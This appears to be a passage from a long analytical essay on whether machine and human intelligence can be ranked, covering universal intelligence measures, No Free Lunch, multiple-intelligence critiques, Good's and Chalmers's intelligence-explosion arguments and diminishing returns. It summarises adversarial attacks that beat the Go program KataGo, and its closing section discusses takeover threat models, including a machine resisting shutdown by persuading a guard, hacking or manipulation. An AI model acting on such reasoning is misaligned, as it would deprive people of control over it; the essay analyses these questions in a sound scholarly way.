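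He also gives a reason to expect other attempts to fail. Programs describe things in strings of digits, and the same thing can be encoded in many ways. For example, a description of a box of gas could list the particles' positions first or their velocities first. Changing the code can change which states have short descriptions, and mathematics alone does not favour one code. This argument identifies an obstacle to a solution and is less conclusive than his proof about the random walk, but nobody seems to have a good answer to it.

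A more modest test would require the translation programs between a candidate machine and some ordinary machine to be short in both directions. This excludes Müller's million-bit machine but is less effective against machines rigged in favour of simple agents. With ε = 0.01, the heaven-and-hell weighting makes ordinary programs only about seven bits longer, because 2^(−7) is a little under 0.01, and the trick itself takes few bits to describe. Leike and Hutter add that the test merely moves the problem to the choice of the ordinary machine.

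In practice, natural-looking choices of machine may still work well. Legg and Veness built a computable approximation to Υ using an eight-symbol programming language with an added command for randomness. They generated random programs in this language to serve as environments, and ran most of their agents in 10,000 samples. In the longest trials, the agents ranked in the expected order, with random behaviour scoring zero and an approximation to AIXI scoring highest. Small changes to the machine made little difference. But Legg and Veness call this only one data point, and the changes they tried were far smaller than a switch to a different kind of language. They expect agents that are good with lists to score higher on a machine built around lists, and agents that are good with logic to score higher on one built around logical rules.

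### The No Free Lunch theorem

The "No Free Lunch" theorem also seems to rule out general intelligence. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that any two methods of searching for the best solution perform equally well on average over all possible problems of a given kind. Critics of general intelligence, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun and his colleagues, have appealed to this theorem. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a version for learning from examples. If there are m possible labels and every way of labelling the cases is equally likely, every algorithm mislabels on average (m − 1)/m of the unseen cases, which is half when there are two labels.

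Strings of three binary digits show why. One predictor always expects each digit to match the one before it, and another always expects it to differ. Both guess 0 for the first digit. The table gives each predictor's number of correct guesses for every possible string.

| | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a repeat | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
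| Expects a change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 12 |

Each predictor makes 24 guesses and gets 12 right. Any predictor gets half its guesses right over all strings of a given length, because among the strings that begin with the same digits, half continue with 0 and half with 1, so either guess is right for half of them. Even a superintelligence would therefore average n/2 correct guesses over all strings of n digits, the same as guessing by coin toss.

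But this average gives every string equal weight, and nearly all strings are noise. Fewer than one in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Lattimore and Hutter observe that if all sequences were equally likely, a thousand years of blue skies would give no reason to expect blue rather than green tomorrow. No one thinks we live in such a world, and human intelligence would be useless there too.

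Suppose instead that each digit has a 90 per cent chance of repeating the one before. The predictor that expects repeats then gets 2.3 of its three guesses right on average (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9), and its rival gets 0.7. Legg and Hutter make the same reply to critics who use the theorem against their measure, which does not weight environments equally.

Even when some problems are more likely than others, an algorithm may do no better than guessing. If the first half of every string is zeros and the second half is coin tosses, a predictor tested only on the second half still gets half its guesses right. Lattimore and Hutter prove that some algorithm does beat guessing when simpler problems are more likely, but they call this result extremely weak because the advantage may be tiny. They also describe an algorithm that picks the simplest rule consistent with its examples and does well on any problem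 with enough structure, though no computer can run it exactly. Even this algorithm needs well-chosen examples. If the right label for a four-digit binary string is its first digit, and all the examples start with 0, the algorithm will probably label everything 0 and so mislabel every string that starts with 1.

The theorem's importance therefore depends on which problems the world contains. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share a lot of structure and that neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, are well suited to it. If so, one system can be better than another at a very wide range of real tasks, even if both do badly on noise.

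### Choosing the environments

Theorem 18 and the No Free Lunch theorem both rely on environments that hardly anyone cares about, so neither is a strong objection to comparing agents over a chosen set. If one agent does better than another on all 50 kinds of problem in a set, for example, the weights don't matter. Bostrom makes this kind of choice with the phrase "of interest".

Legg and Veness suggest making the choice of reference machine depend less on taste by using a more elaborate one that resembles the real world. Each challenge would then count in proportion to how often it arises there. Such a machine would be far harder to build, and frequency is a poor guide to importance. Proving a new theorem is rare, so a measure based on frequency would give mathematics almost no weight.

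People who choose the set also have to watch for real versions of the buddy environment. A poetry prize that accepts only human entrants is one, because a machine loses no matter what it writes. If the set included that prize, no machine could dominate the best human poet, but we would learn nothing about the poems from that result.

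## The view that abilities are many and cannot be ranked

How minds rank on a test depends partly on which tasks it includes and how much each one counts. Some writers conclude that no ranking of minds can be correct, because they think intelligence is a collection of separate abilities with no common unit for comparing them. On the strictest version of this view, it makes no sense to call a machine smarter than a person. Those who hold milder versions accept the comparison but expect machines to remain better than people at some things and worse at others.

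### Kelly's argument and Felten's reply

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, defended the strict version in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog The Technium. He thinks most technical people picture intelligence as something like loudness, with small animals at the quiet end, geniuses at the loud end and future machines far beyond them. He compares this to the old idea of a ladder of life. Biologists now draw evolution as a branching tree with every living species equally far from the root, so a cockroach is as evolved as a human. Kelly believes minds vary in a similar way. Each combines many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and several sorts of memory, and can be strong in one and weak in another. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

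The parallel with evolution is weaker than it looks. Cheetahs and tortoises have been evolving for equally long, and the cheetah is still faster.

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. He leaves open whether intelligence has one dimension or many, but argues that the comparison would still be meaningful if it had many. His example is playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, and hitting with accuracy and power, among other skills. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of these skills, and is therefore a better centre fielder by dominance, although no single skill underlies the position.

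Felten's reply seems to refute the inference from "many dimensions" to "meaningless". Kelly himself relies on the same comparison when he predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". To make that prediction, he must understand what it would mean for a machine to be better at everything, so his claim works better as a forecast than as a point about meaning.

A reader who commented on Felten's post raised a better objection, that we know fairly well which skills make a good centre fielder and can measure them, but have no agreed list for intelligence. That is true, but comparing machines with people field by field requires only a list of fields, not a list of mental abilities. We can find out whether a machine proves harder theorems than any mathematician without knowing which abilities the work draws on.

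### Animal minds

Kelly challenges believers in a single scale to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale, and says there is no scientific evidence for any such ranking. He also says that a squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years. This probably overstates squirrels' memory, but some seed-storing birds do find thousands of hidden stores months later, which few people could do without notes. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that humans also can't detect electric fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation. They add that apes presumably have general intelligence too, so it is unclear why humans should be the standard for it.

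These examples show that humans don't outperform every other species on every mental task, but some experiments suggest that many pairs of species can still be ranked. *Do Some Taxa Have Better Domain-General Cognition Than Others?* (Deaner et al., 2006) combined studies of non-human primates and found that some groups, especially the great apes, did better on a wide variety of problems.

Other experiments fit Kelly's view better. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged about two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on tasks involving space, quantity and cause. But the children did far better on social tasks, such as learning from a demonstration, so the size of their overall lead depends on how much weight those tasks are given.

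### How much the weights matter

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. Everyone fails in most environments. Human plans fail in the deep sea or inside a star, and a language model is useless on an unpowered server in the desert. They see no non-arbitrary way to list all the goals and environments, let alone weight them, so they expect equally plausible measures to disagree.

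But how far this undermines a comparison depends on how lopsided it is. Suppose people can't agree on the weights but do agree that no field should count more than k times as much as any other. Add up A's leads over B in the fields where A is ahead, and call the total G. Add up B's leads in the other fields, and call that total L. The weighting that treats A worst gives a weight of 1 to each field where A leads and k to each field where it trails, which leaves A with a margin of

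G − kL.

So A comes out ahead on every permitted weighting if and only if G is more than k times L.

The invented poet scored 4, 6 and 9 in number theory, ethics and poetry, and the mathematician scored 9, 5 and 3. The poet leads by 1 point in ethics and 6 in poetry, and trails by 5 in number theory, so the order can reverse if one field may count more than 7/5, or 1.4, times as much as another. The machine, which scored 9, 7 and 8, leads the poet by a total of 6 points in number theory and ethics and trails by 1 in poetry, so the poet could overtake it only if poetry counted more than six times as much as the other fields. If the machine led by a total of 60 points across a longer list of fields and trailed by 1, the factor would be 60. People could still argue about its exact score, but hardly anyone would choose weights that put the poet first.

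Chilson and Schwitzgebel come close to accepting this. They say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If nearly all the plausible metrics agree, the choice of metric can't make much difference to that conclusion.

Their argument is harder to answer when it concerns the list of abilities. Suppose someone splits poetry into seven forms, from sonnets to limericks, and the poet leads the machine by one point in each. If every entry counts equally, the poet's leads now add up to 7 points and the machine's to 6. Equal weights are therefore not neutral, because the result depends on how the abilities are divided.

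Dividing fields more finely can also remove a machine's dominance. A machine might write better poems than anyone overall but worse limericks. A long enough list will probably include something a person does better, even if it is as narrow as writing about their own grandmother. So anyone who claims that a machine dominates us has to say how finely they divide the fields. The divisions that universities and prize committees already use would be a sensible choice, since nobody drew them up with this argument in mind.

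The usual list also consists of tasks that humans favour, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel call anthropocentric. This is a fair objection to a measure of intelligence in general, but it does little to weaken the claim that machines could surpass us in our own fields, because a list that favours human strengths makes it harder for machines to outperform us.

### Savant systems and strange intelligence

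Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider. In a forthcoming paper, "The Global Brain Argument", she divides "hyperintelligent" AI into superintelligences and "savant systems", which far exceed humans at some things and fall far below us at others. Her examples include chatbots such as ChatGPT, which already had superhuman abilities but were deficient in ways that normal adults are not. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite counting as a task that has been hard for such systems.

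Schneider thinks we could be misled by the common expectation that AI will progress from narrow skills to a human-like general intelligence, and then to superintelligence. For a chatbot to match an ordinary person in everything, developers would have to make it worse at what it does best, as well as repair its weaknesses. A system might therefore never pass through a human-like stage, and people waiting for one as a warning could miss what was happening.

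A defender of the single scale could reply that a machine could reach an overall human level with a mixture of abilities unlike a human's, just as climbers on different paths all pass the three-quarter mark on the way to the summit. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call minds that work like ours "familiar intelligence" and those that don't "strange intelligence". The difference is one of degree. A dog's mind is more familiar to us than an octopus's, but an octopus, like us, has to find food and a mate. AI systems share neither our biology nor our evolutionary history, and their makers choose their goals. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect such systems to combine superhuman insight with errors few people would make, sometimes in the same field. They also expect humans to keep some advantages as long as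 our architecture differs from AI's.

The first of these predictions is better supported than the second. Because a machine works differently from us, its lead over us will probably be larger in some fields than in others. But if the best humans score 10 in each of three fields, a machine that scores 12, 30 and 18 still beats them in all three, despite its uneven profile. A pocket calculator does arithmetic differently from us, yet we have kept no advantage at any operation it performs. A lasting human lead would need some further explanation, such as a limit on how many skills one system can have.

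### Limited resources and specialised skills

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun, offer such an explanation in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that evolution specialised humans in the skills needed to survive in the physical world. We find walking easy and chess hard because our ancestors needed to walk, while for computers it has been the other way round.

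One might reply that people are general in a different sense, since a person can learn to specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues answer with the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. He shows how far a human can adapt to chess, yet modern programs play far better, and such a program isn't particularly hard to write. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. In their view, we feel general because we can't perceive our own blind spots. (Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disputes this and calls human brains extremely general.)

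The example shows that the best human chess player is a long way from the best possible one. It doesn't show that machines have to specialise too, so Goldfeder and colleagues argue for that separately, from limited resources. A system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so one that concentrates on a few will do better. They also cite the No Free Lunch theorem, but it concerns averages over all possible problems, so little follows from it about the much smaller set that people care about. Kelly argues similarly from engineering, where designers can't optimise everything at once.

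These arguments compare a general machine with a specialised one of the same size, and the specialist may well win. But they don't show that the best humans will stay ahead of a general machine. Suppose a machine divides 100 units of computing power equally among 50 fields, giving each 2. A specialist that puts all 100 units into one field will probably beat it there, but the general machine still beats the best human in that field if 2 units are enough to do so. If they aren't, its developers can build one with 10,000 units, which gives each field 200, twice what the specialist had. A human brain can't be enlarged like this. Whether the extra computing power would be enough depends on the field.

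Skills can also support one another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share a structure, though it can do harm when they compete for the same capacity. Even when skills compete, one system can keep them separate. Goldfeder and colleagues say that different AIs should fold proteins and laundry, but they allow that a combined system might match the specialists if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each task to a dedicated part. Some current models already send different inputs to different parts of the network. Adding parts takes more storage, but it needn't add much computation per question.

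That greatly weakens the comparison with living things, in which one body has to serve every purpose. A bundle of specialists would have other weaknesses. It would need to choose which specialist to use, and it might struggle with a patent dispute about a protein, which takes both law and biology. One could also object that a bundle isn't really a single mind, but Kelly can't easily do so, because he follows the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in describing the human mind as a society of minds.

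A general learning method can produce specialised skills. DeepMind's program AlphaZero used one method to reach superhuman strength in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but it trained a separate network for each game.

Goldfeder and colleagues have something similar in mind when they propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" as the aim of AI research. They define it as intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills, because a checklist of skills would never be complete. But learning speed doesn't give a single ranking either. If one system learns chess in a day and Welsh in a month, and another does the reverse, ranking them requires deciding how much weight to give each skill. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

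Their aim is also close to the one Kelly calls a myth. A system that could learn to exceed us at any human task would meet Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine if it had enough time and memory. It might forget one skill while learning the next, but it could keep them all if it could store a copy of itself after each course of training.

### A circle within one game

Comparing minds field by field assumes that it is clear who is better within each field, which isn't always true in Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a program that learned the game mainly by playing against itself, beats human professionals.

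In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to defeat the Go program KataGo. This adversary trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict its replies. Its training took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet it won over 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move, the adversary won 72 per cent of games.

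The adversary is a poor Go player, but it beats KataGo by steering the game towards a kind of position that KataGo misjudges. KataGo then loses a large group of stones. Most amateurs don't make this mistake, so they can beat the adversary. So KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo.

No ranking can put each of these players above everyone it beats. Elo ratings can't represent these results either, because they assume that odds multiply along a chain of players. The adversary's win rate of 97 per cent against KataGo means odds of about 32 to 1. Assuming KataGo beats a certain amateur 999 times in 1,000, the odds that the adversary beats that amateur should be 32 × 999, or about 32,000 to 1, but the amateur is actually the favourite.

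One could instead rank players by their average results, but that ranking depends on who takes part. Suppose everyone plays everyone else once and the favourite always wins. In a tournament with ten amateurs, one KataGo and one adversary, KataGo wins 10 of its 11 games and the adversary wins 1. In a tournament with ten copies of KataGo, one amateur and one adversary, the adversary wins 10 of its 11 games and finishes first. The choice of opponents affects this ranking just as the choice of weights affects a comparison across fields. The volunteers who train KataGo rate its networks against a variety of others "to avoid rock-paper-scissors". They also warn that the ratings may be slightly inflated, because all the opponents are KataGo networks.

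A weakness like KataGo's does little damage in ordinary play, where the dangerous positions rarely arise, but it is ruinous against an opponent who can create them in every game. A mathematician with a similar blind spot would fail only on the problems that happened to fall within it, unless a rival was choosing the problems. Circles of this kind are therefore a bigger threat to rankings in contests than in fields where no opponent sets the problems.

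These circles also depend on imperfect play. Go is a finite game, so a perfect strategy exists in principle, and nobody could lure a perfect player out of a winning position. Wang and colleagues cite earlier researchers who argued that circles become rarer in real games as players improve. KataGo was far stronger than any human in normal play, but its play was evidently not close enough to perfect to prevent them.

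It is therefore hard to say whether KataGo was better at Go than the best human. Wang and colleagues report that human experts learned the attack and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs consistently. KataGo could beat a professional who had never heard of the attack but lose to one who had studied it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against treating one bizarre failure as proof that a system lacks intelligence, and compare such failures to the optical illusions that fool people. Their warning seems right about KataGo's overall strength, but anyone who says that a machine dominates us at Go has to specify whether the human may prepare for that particular machine.

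The weakness has been hard to remove. KataGo's developers began training it on examples of the dangerous positions in December 2022, and its later versions defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested that repair and two others by training new adversaries. The table gives the results when the defending program searched about 65,000 positions before each move.

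| Repair | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on examples of the dangerous positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against ever-newer adversaries | 42% |
| Replacing the type of neural network | 78% |

The program learned only narrow lessons from the second repair. After each round, it usually beat the adversaries it had met, then lost to a new one that exploited a variation on the same mistake. Human players handle these variations about equally easily. The repairs did make attacks harder. One adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, won 81 per cent of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, the new attacks also took more computing power to find than attacks on an undefended KataGo.

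The third repair tested a popular explanation of the weakness. KataGo's network processed the board by building up from small patches, so it might have had trouble with groups of stones spread over a wide area. Tseng and colleagues replaced it with a transformer, the type of network used in language models, which can relate distant points directly. The new program was about as strong as the best humans when it searched deeply, but it had the same weakness. The researchers suspect that training by self-play causes it, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never learn to punish a mistake that they all make.

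Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that mixes the two types. On 24 games from the original attack, the mixed network cut the attack's success rate from 70 to 24 per cent. But those games came from an old adversary, and the repairs that Tseng and colleagues tested had worked better against old adversaries than new ones.

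KataGo adopted a transformer design in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei reports in *Transformers Are Here* that the new network misreads complicated fights less often, though the company sells Go analysis based on that network. Nobody seems to have published a test of the new network against an adversary trained to beat it.

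## The view that machines could surpass us without a single scale

A person can believe that minds have many separate abilities, with no correct way to add them up, and still expect machines to surpass us. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two well-known writers on the dangers of AI, hold this view. On the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer no to the question *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, meaning a single number. They also accept that more hardware may not always produce a smarter machine, that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power, and that progress can run into bottlenecks. But they see no reason why those limits should lie close to human ability. They point out that humans "blow chimpanzees out of the water" even though animal intelligence isn't a single number either.

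### Davis's criticism

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the computer scientist Ernest Davis as an example of the criticism they are answering. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a one-dimensional quantity with almost no upper limit. He expected Bostrom to call this a simplification, but thought that the prediction that machines would move quickly from human to superhuman intelligence depended on it.

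Bostrom agrees with Yudkowsky that the difference between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny compared with the difference between a man and a mouse. He infers that AI will take much longer to get from mouse to man than from an average man to Einstein. Davis accepts the comparison but not the inference. He argues that we know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the abilities all people share, so the last step could be hard even if it is short. He seems to be right, because even if someone could measure the distance between two minds, they could not infer from that alone how long engineers would need to cross it.

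Davis also doubts that power grows with intelligence. He says that brains grew far more before humans appeared than in the final stage, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. He suggests that a supercomputer might compare to us as an elephant does to a mouse, with greater intelligence but no comparable gain in power. He adds that a slow machine can do anything a fast one can if its users are willing to wait.

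The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, replied in 2015 in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. It quotes Bostrom's remark that a mind could be represented as a profile of many abilities instead, and his warning that the equations are only for illustration. MIRI calculates that scientists who thought a million times faster than us would do about 115 years of work in an hour. Davis is right about waiting, but that is little comfort, since a rival doesn't have to wait for us. MIRI concedes that fast thinking would help less if a discovery required building a particle accelerator first.

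### Humans and chimpanzees

The chimpanzee comparison does show that one kind of mind can have an enormous practical advantage over another without an agreed scale for comparing them. Humans keep chimpanzees in zoos, and we can recognize that advantage without deciding how to weigh spatial memory against language.

It is less clear how much of that advantage comes from individual intelligence. In the experiments by Herrmann, Call and colleagues, young children clearly beat chimpanzees only at social tasks. Adults would do better, but no adult could have reached the moon alone. The engineers who got there used mathematics, metallurgy and writing that people had built up over many generations. Human brains have not grown noticeably in the last 10,000 years, yet most of the growth in our power has come in that time. MIRI itself credits our advantage over chimpanzees to both intelligence and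 accumulated knowledge.

This makes it risky to infer from the comparison between humans and chimpanzees that a small improvement in a mind will bring a huge gain in power. If the improvement mattered mainly because it let knowledge accumulate, the gain can't be repeated, because a species can start accumulating knowledge only once and ours already has. Chimpanzees can't read our books, but both we and machines can learn from them, so a machine's lead over us would have to come from something else.

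Culture may not protect us for long, though. Some critics of the philosopher David Chalmers, whose version of the argument comes below, thought that AI would lack the body or the culture that human intelligence depends on. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers that builders can include them. Language models already learn from a great deal of human writing. Developers can also copy a trained model exactly, while every child has to start again. Machines that added to knowledge much faster than we do could pull ahead of us roughly as we pulled ahead of chimpanzees. The comparison shows that this could happen, but a single case is little evidence of how likely it is or how long it would take.

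### Good's intelligence explosion

People who expect the gap to open quickly usually rely on Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which has four steps:

1. People build a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine is better at it than any human.
3. The machine can therefore design a better machine than any that humans can design, and so a better one than itself.
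4. The same reasoning applies to the machine it designs, and to every machine after that.

Good's argument depends on ability in only one field, the design of machines. It would still work if the first machine surpassed us at designing machines and at nothing else. "Better" in the third step has to mean better at design, because the chain would end if a machine designed a stronger chess program instead of a better designer. The argument therefore requires ranking designers by their skill at design, but it doesn't require ranking minds overall.

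In his argument, he doesn't say how large the improvements will be. If the first machine scores 1, and its successors score 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, with each gain half the size of the last, the machines improve forever and never reach 2.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tried to fill this gap. The first version of his argument has three premises, each on the condition that nothing prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities, as a war or a decision to stop might.

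Chalmers's first premise is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, probably within centuries. He argues that the brain is a machine, and that engineers will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom objected that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence, and that our existence doesn't rule this out, because only planets where evolution succeeded have anyone to ask the question. Chalmers later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, partly for this reason.

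The second premise is that human-level AI will lead, within decades, to AI more intelligent than any human. This depends on how people build the first human-level AI, because some methods can't be improved to produce greater intelligence. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it wouldn't produce geniuses, and copying a brain more accurately wouldn't make the copy more intelligent than the original. Programs and learning methods, however, can usually be improved. Anyone who rejects the premise would have to hold that humans happen to be at or near a limit on intelligence, which Chalmers finds implausible.

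The third premise is that AI more intelligent than any human will lead, again within decades, to AI as far beyond us as the most intelligent human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers relies on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains are instead 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and keep halving, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

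This version does need a single scale, and the scale must measure how large the gap between a person and a mouse is compared with other gaps.

### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers then restates the argument with two capacities, G and H, in place of intelligence. G is a capacity, such as programming ability, that helps a system build systems with more of that capacity. H is a capacity we care about for its own sake, such as skill at a particular kind of reasoning.

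Let G′ be the highest level of G in any system that a given system can create. G is then self-amplifying, starting from us, if two things are true:

- G′(us) > G(us), so we can build something with more G than we have.
- If a is one of our successors (or us) and has more G than b, then G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

Suppose the best human programmers score 100 and can build a machine that scores 110. That machine has 1.1 times their ability, so by the second condition it can build one that scores at least 1.1 × 110, or 121. The next can reach 133, and so on without limit.

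If enough G always brings any given level of H, then H rises as G does. Chalmers needs this to hold only for one type of machine that we can build and that can build more of its type. A machine with a lot of G doesn't need to have H itself, as long as it can build something that does. For example, a brilliant programmer with no ear for verse might write a program that produces good poems.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) concludes that the dispute over whether general intelligence exists is irrelevant here. That is right for G, but the dispute still matters for H. If programming ability rose sharply while scientific judgement did not improve, the result would be an explosion in software and little else. Chalmers calls the strength of these correlations an open question and warns that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines.

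The new version still needs a scale for G. Its second condition compares ratios, so it must make sense to say that one programmer is 1.1 times as good as another. Chalmers admits that if his original argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic measure, and the same goes for G. The machines that scored 100, 110 and 121 would score 2, 2.04 and 2.08 on a logarithmic scale, and each percentage gain would be slightly smaller than the one before. It is safest to state the conclusion in terms of concrete achievements, such as writing a program that has defeated every human team, because whether a machine can do that doesn't depend on the choice of units.

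### Diminishing returns

Chalmers's reply repeats a parody of Good's argument that a teacher offered at one of his talks. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teachers can teach other teachers, a superteacher could produce even better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion". No such explosion has happened. A teacher who is 10 per cent better probably doesn't produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the pupils' brains limit how good they can become in any case. Designing AI may differ in both respects, but that needs to be shown.

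In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and disputes the hypothesis's assumptions about growth. His objections therefore apply to programming ability as much as to intelligence. He thinks the claim that growth will keep accelerating for a long time is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, since fast growth usually stops. For example, a 1960 model of world population extended the trend of the time and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

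Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad adds that a single slow component can stall self-improvement. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the whole process gets only ten times faster. Chip factories, for example, take time to build however clever their designers are.

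Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality is that Turing's design ability was only a fairly small amount above an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one data point, from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries remained. He also doubts that the systems Turing designed could design anything. This second reply seems decisive against the example, because an intelligence explosion requires each machine to be a better designer than the last, and Turing's machines couldn't design.

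An explosion is still possible with diminishing returns if the machines doing the research improve faster than the work gets harder. Suppose that a machine does all the research on its successors, and that a machine with twice the ability works twice as fast. Progress then speeds up if each doubling of ability takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slows down if it takes more. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, and the first takes 12 months, the next two take 9 months and 6.75 months. All the later doublings would fit within 48 months of the start, unless physical limits intervened. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months.

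Computer chips are one of Thorstad's examples of falling research productivity. The research needed to double the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. But the number doubled about 21 times, so each doubling took only about 15 per cent more research than the one before. Machine researchers could more than offset that increase if each doubling made them over 15 per cent more productive, but nobody knows whether it would. Thorstad argues that ability grows much more slowly than hardware, and cites a survey in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. The chess ratings are weak evidence for this, because a steady rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether the gains are "linear" therefore depends on the choice of scale,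 just as "proportionate" does.

Economists have a similar disagreement. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* quotes evidence that research productivity is falling sharply, which seems to undercut forecasts of explosive growth. It also cites Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's reply that growth can still accelerate if the returns to new ideas diminish slowly enough. In *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson answer the philosophical critics with evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth can occur, but conclude only that the singularity hypothesis deserves serious attention. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could soon change AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

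Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is instead that people or machines will choose not to build the next system. Machines could surpass us even without an intelligence explosion. Thorstad disputes the claim that growth will continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, but a machine may need only a few more years of ordinary improvement by human engineers to exceed the best human in a field.

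### Every field, or enough of them

Good's definition requires a machine to surpass the best human in every field, which is hard even for a machine that is very likely to succeed in each. Suppose a machine has an independent 95 per cent chance of surpassing the best human in each of 20 fields. Its chance of succeeding in all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, while its chance of succeeding in at least 18 is about 92 per cent. One can therefore be confident that machines will surpass us in nearly every field and still expect them to fall short in at least one.

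Correlation between the fields makes it more likely that the machine wins all of them. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that a shared obstacle makes the machine fail in every field, and the remaining risk is independent from field to field. The chance of winning any one field is still 95 per cent, but the chance of winning all 20 rises to about 78 per cent. If the machine always won either every field or none, the chance of winning all 20 would be 95 per cent.

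Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe require only that the machine be very good at whatever would decide a conflict with people, not that it surpass them at everything. MIRI lists the abilities that concern Bostrom as strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. He expects a self-improving machine to favour electrical engineering over impressionist painting, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and better infrastructure. A machine that wanted to stop people from switching it off would benefit from being able to plan ahead and persuade a guard, but wouldn't need to be good at poetry or metaphysics. So one of Schneider's "savant systems" could be dangerous without being a superintelligence.

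It's harder to say how much of these abilities would be enough. Thorstad notes that more recent arguments, such as one by Joe Carlsmith, replace Bostrom's "superpowers" with more ordinary advantages, including hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons. He thinks these arguments still have to show how such advantages could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it, when even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably do neither. Slower progress would also give people more time to react. These are reasonable demands, and they don't depend on how well a machine writes poetry.

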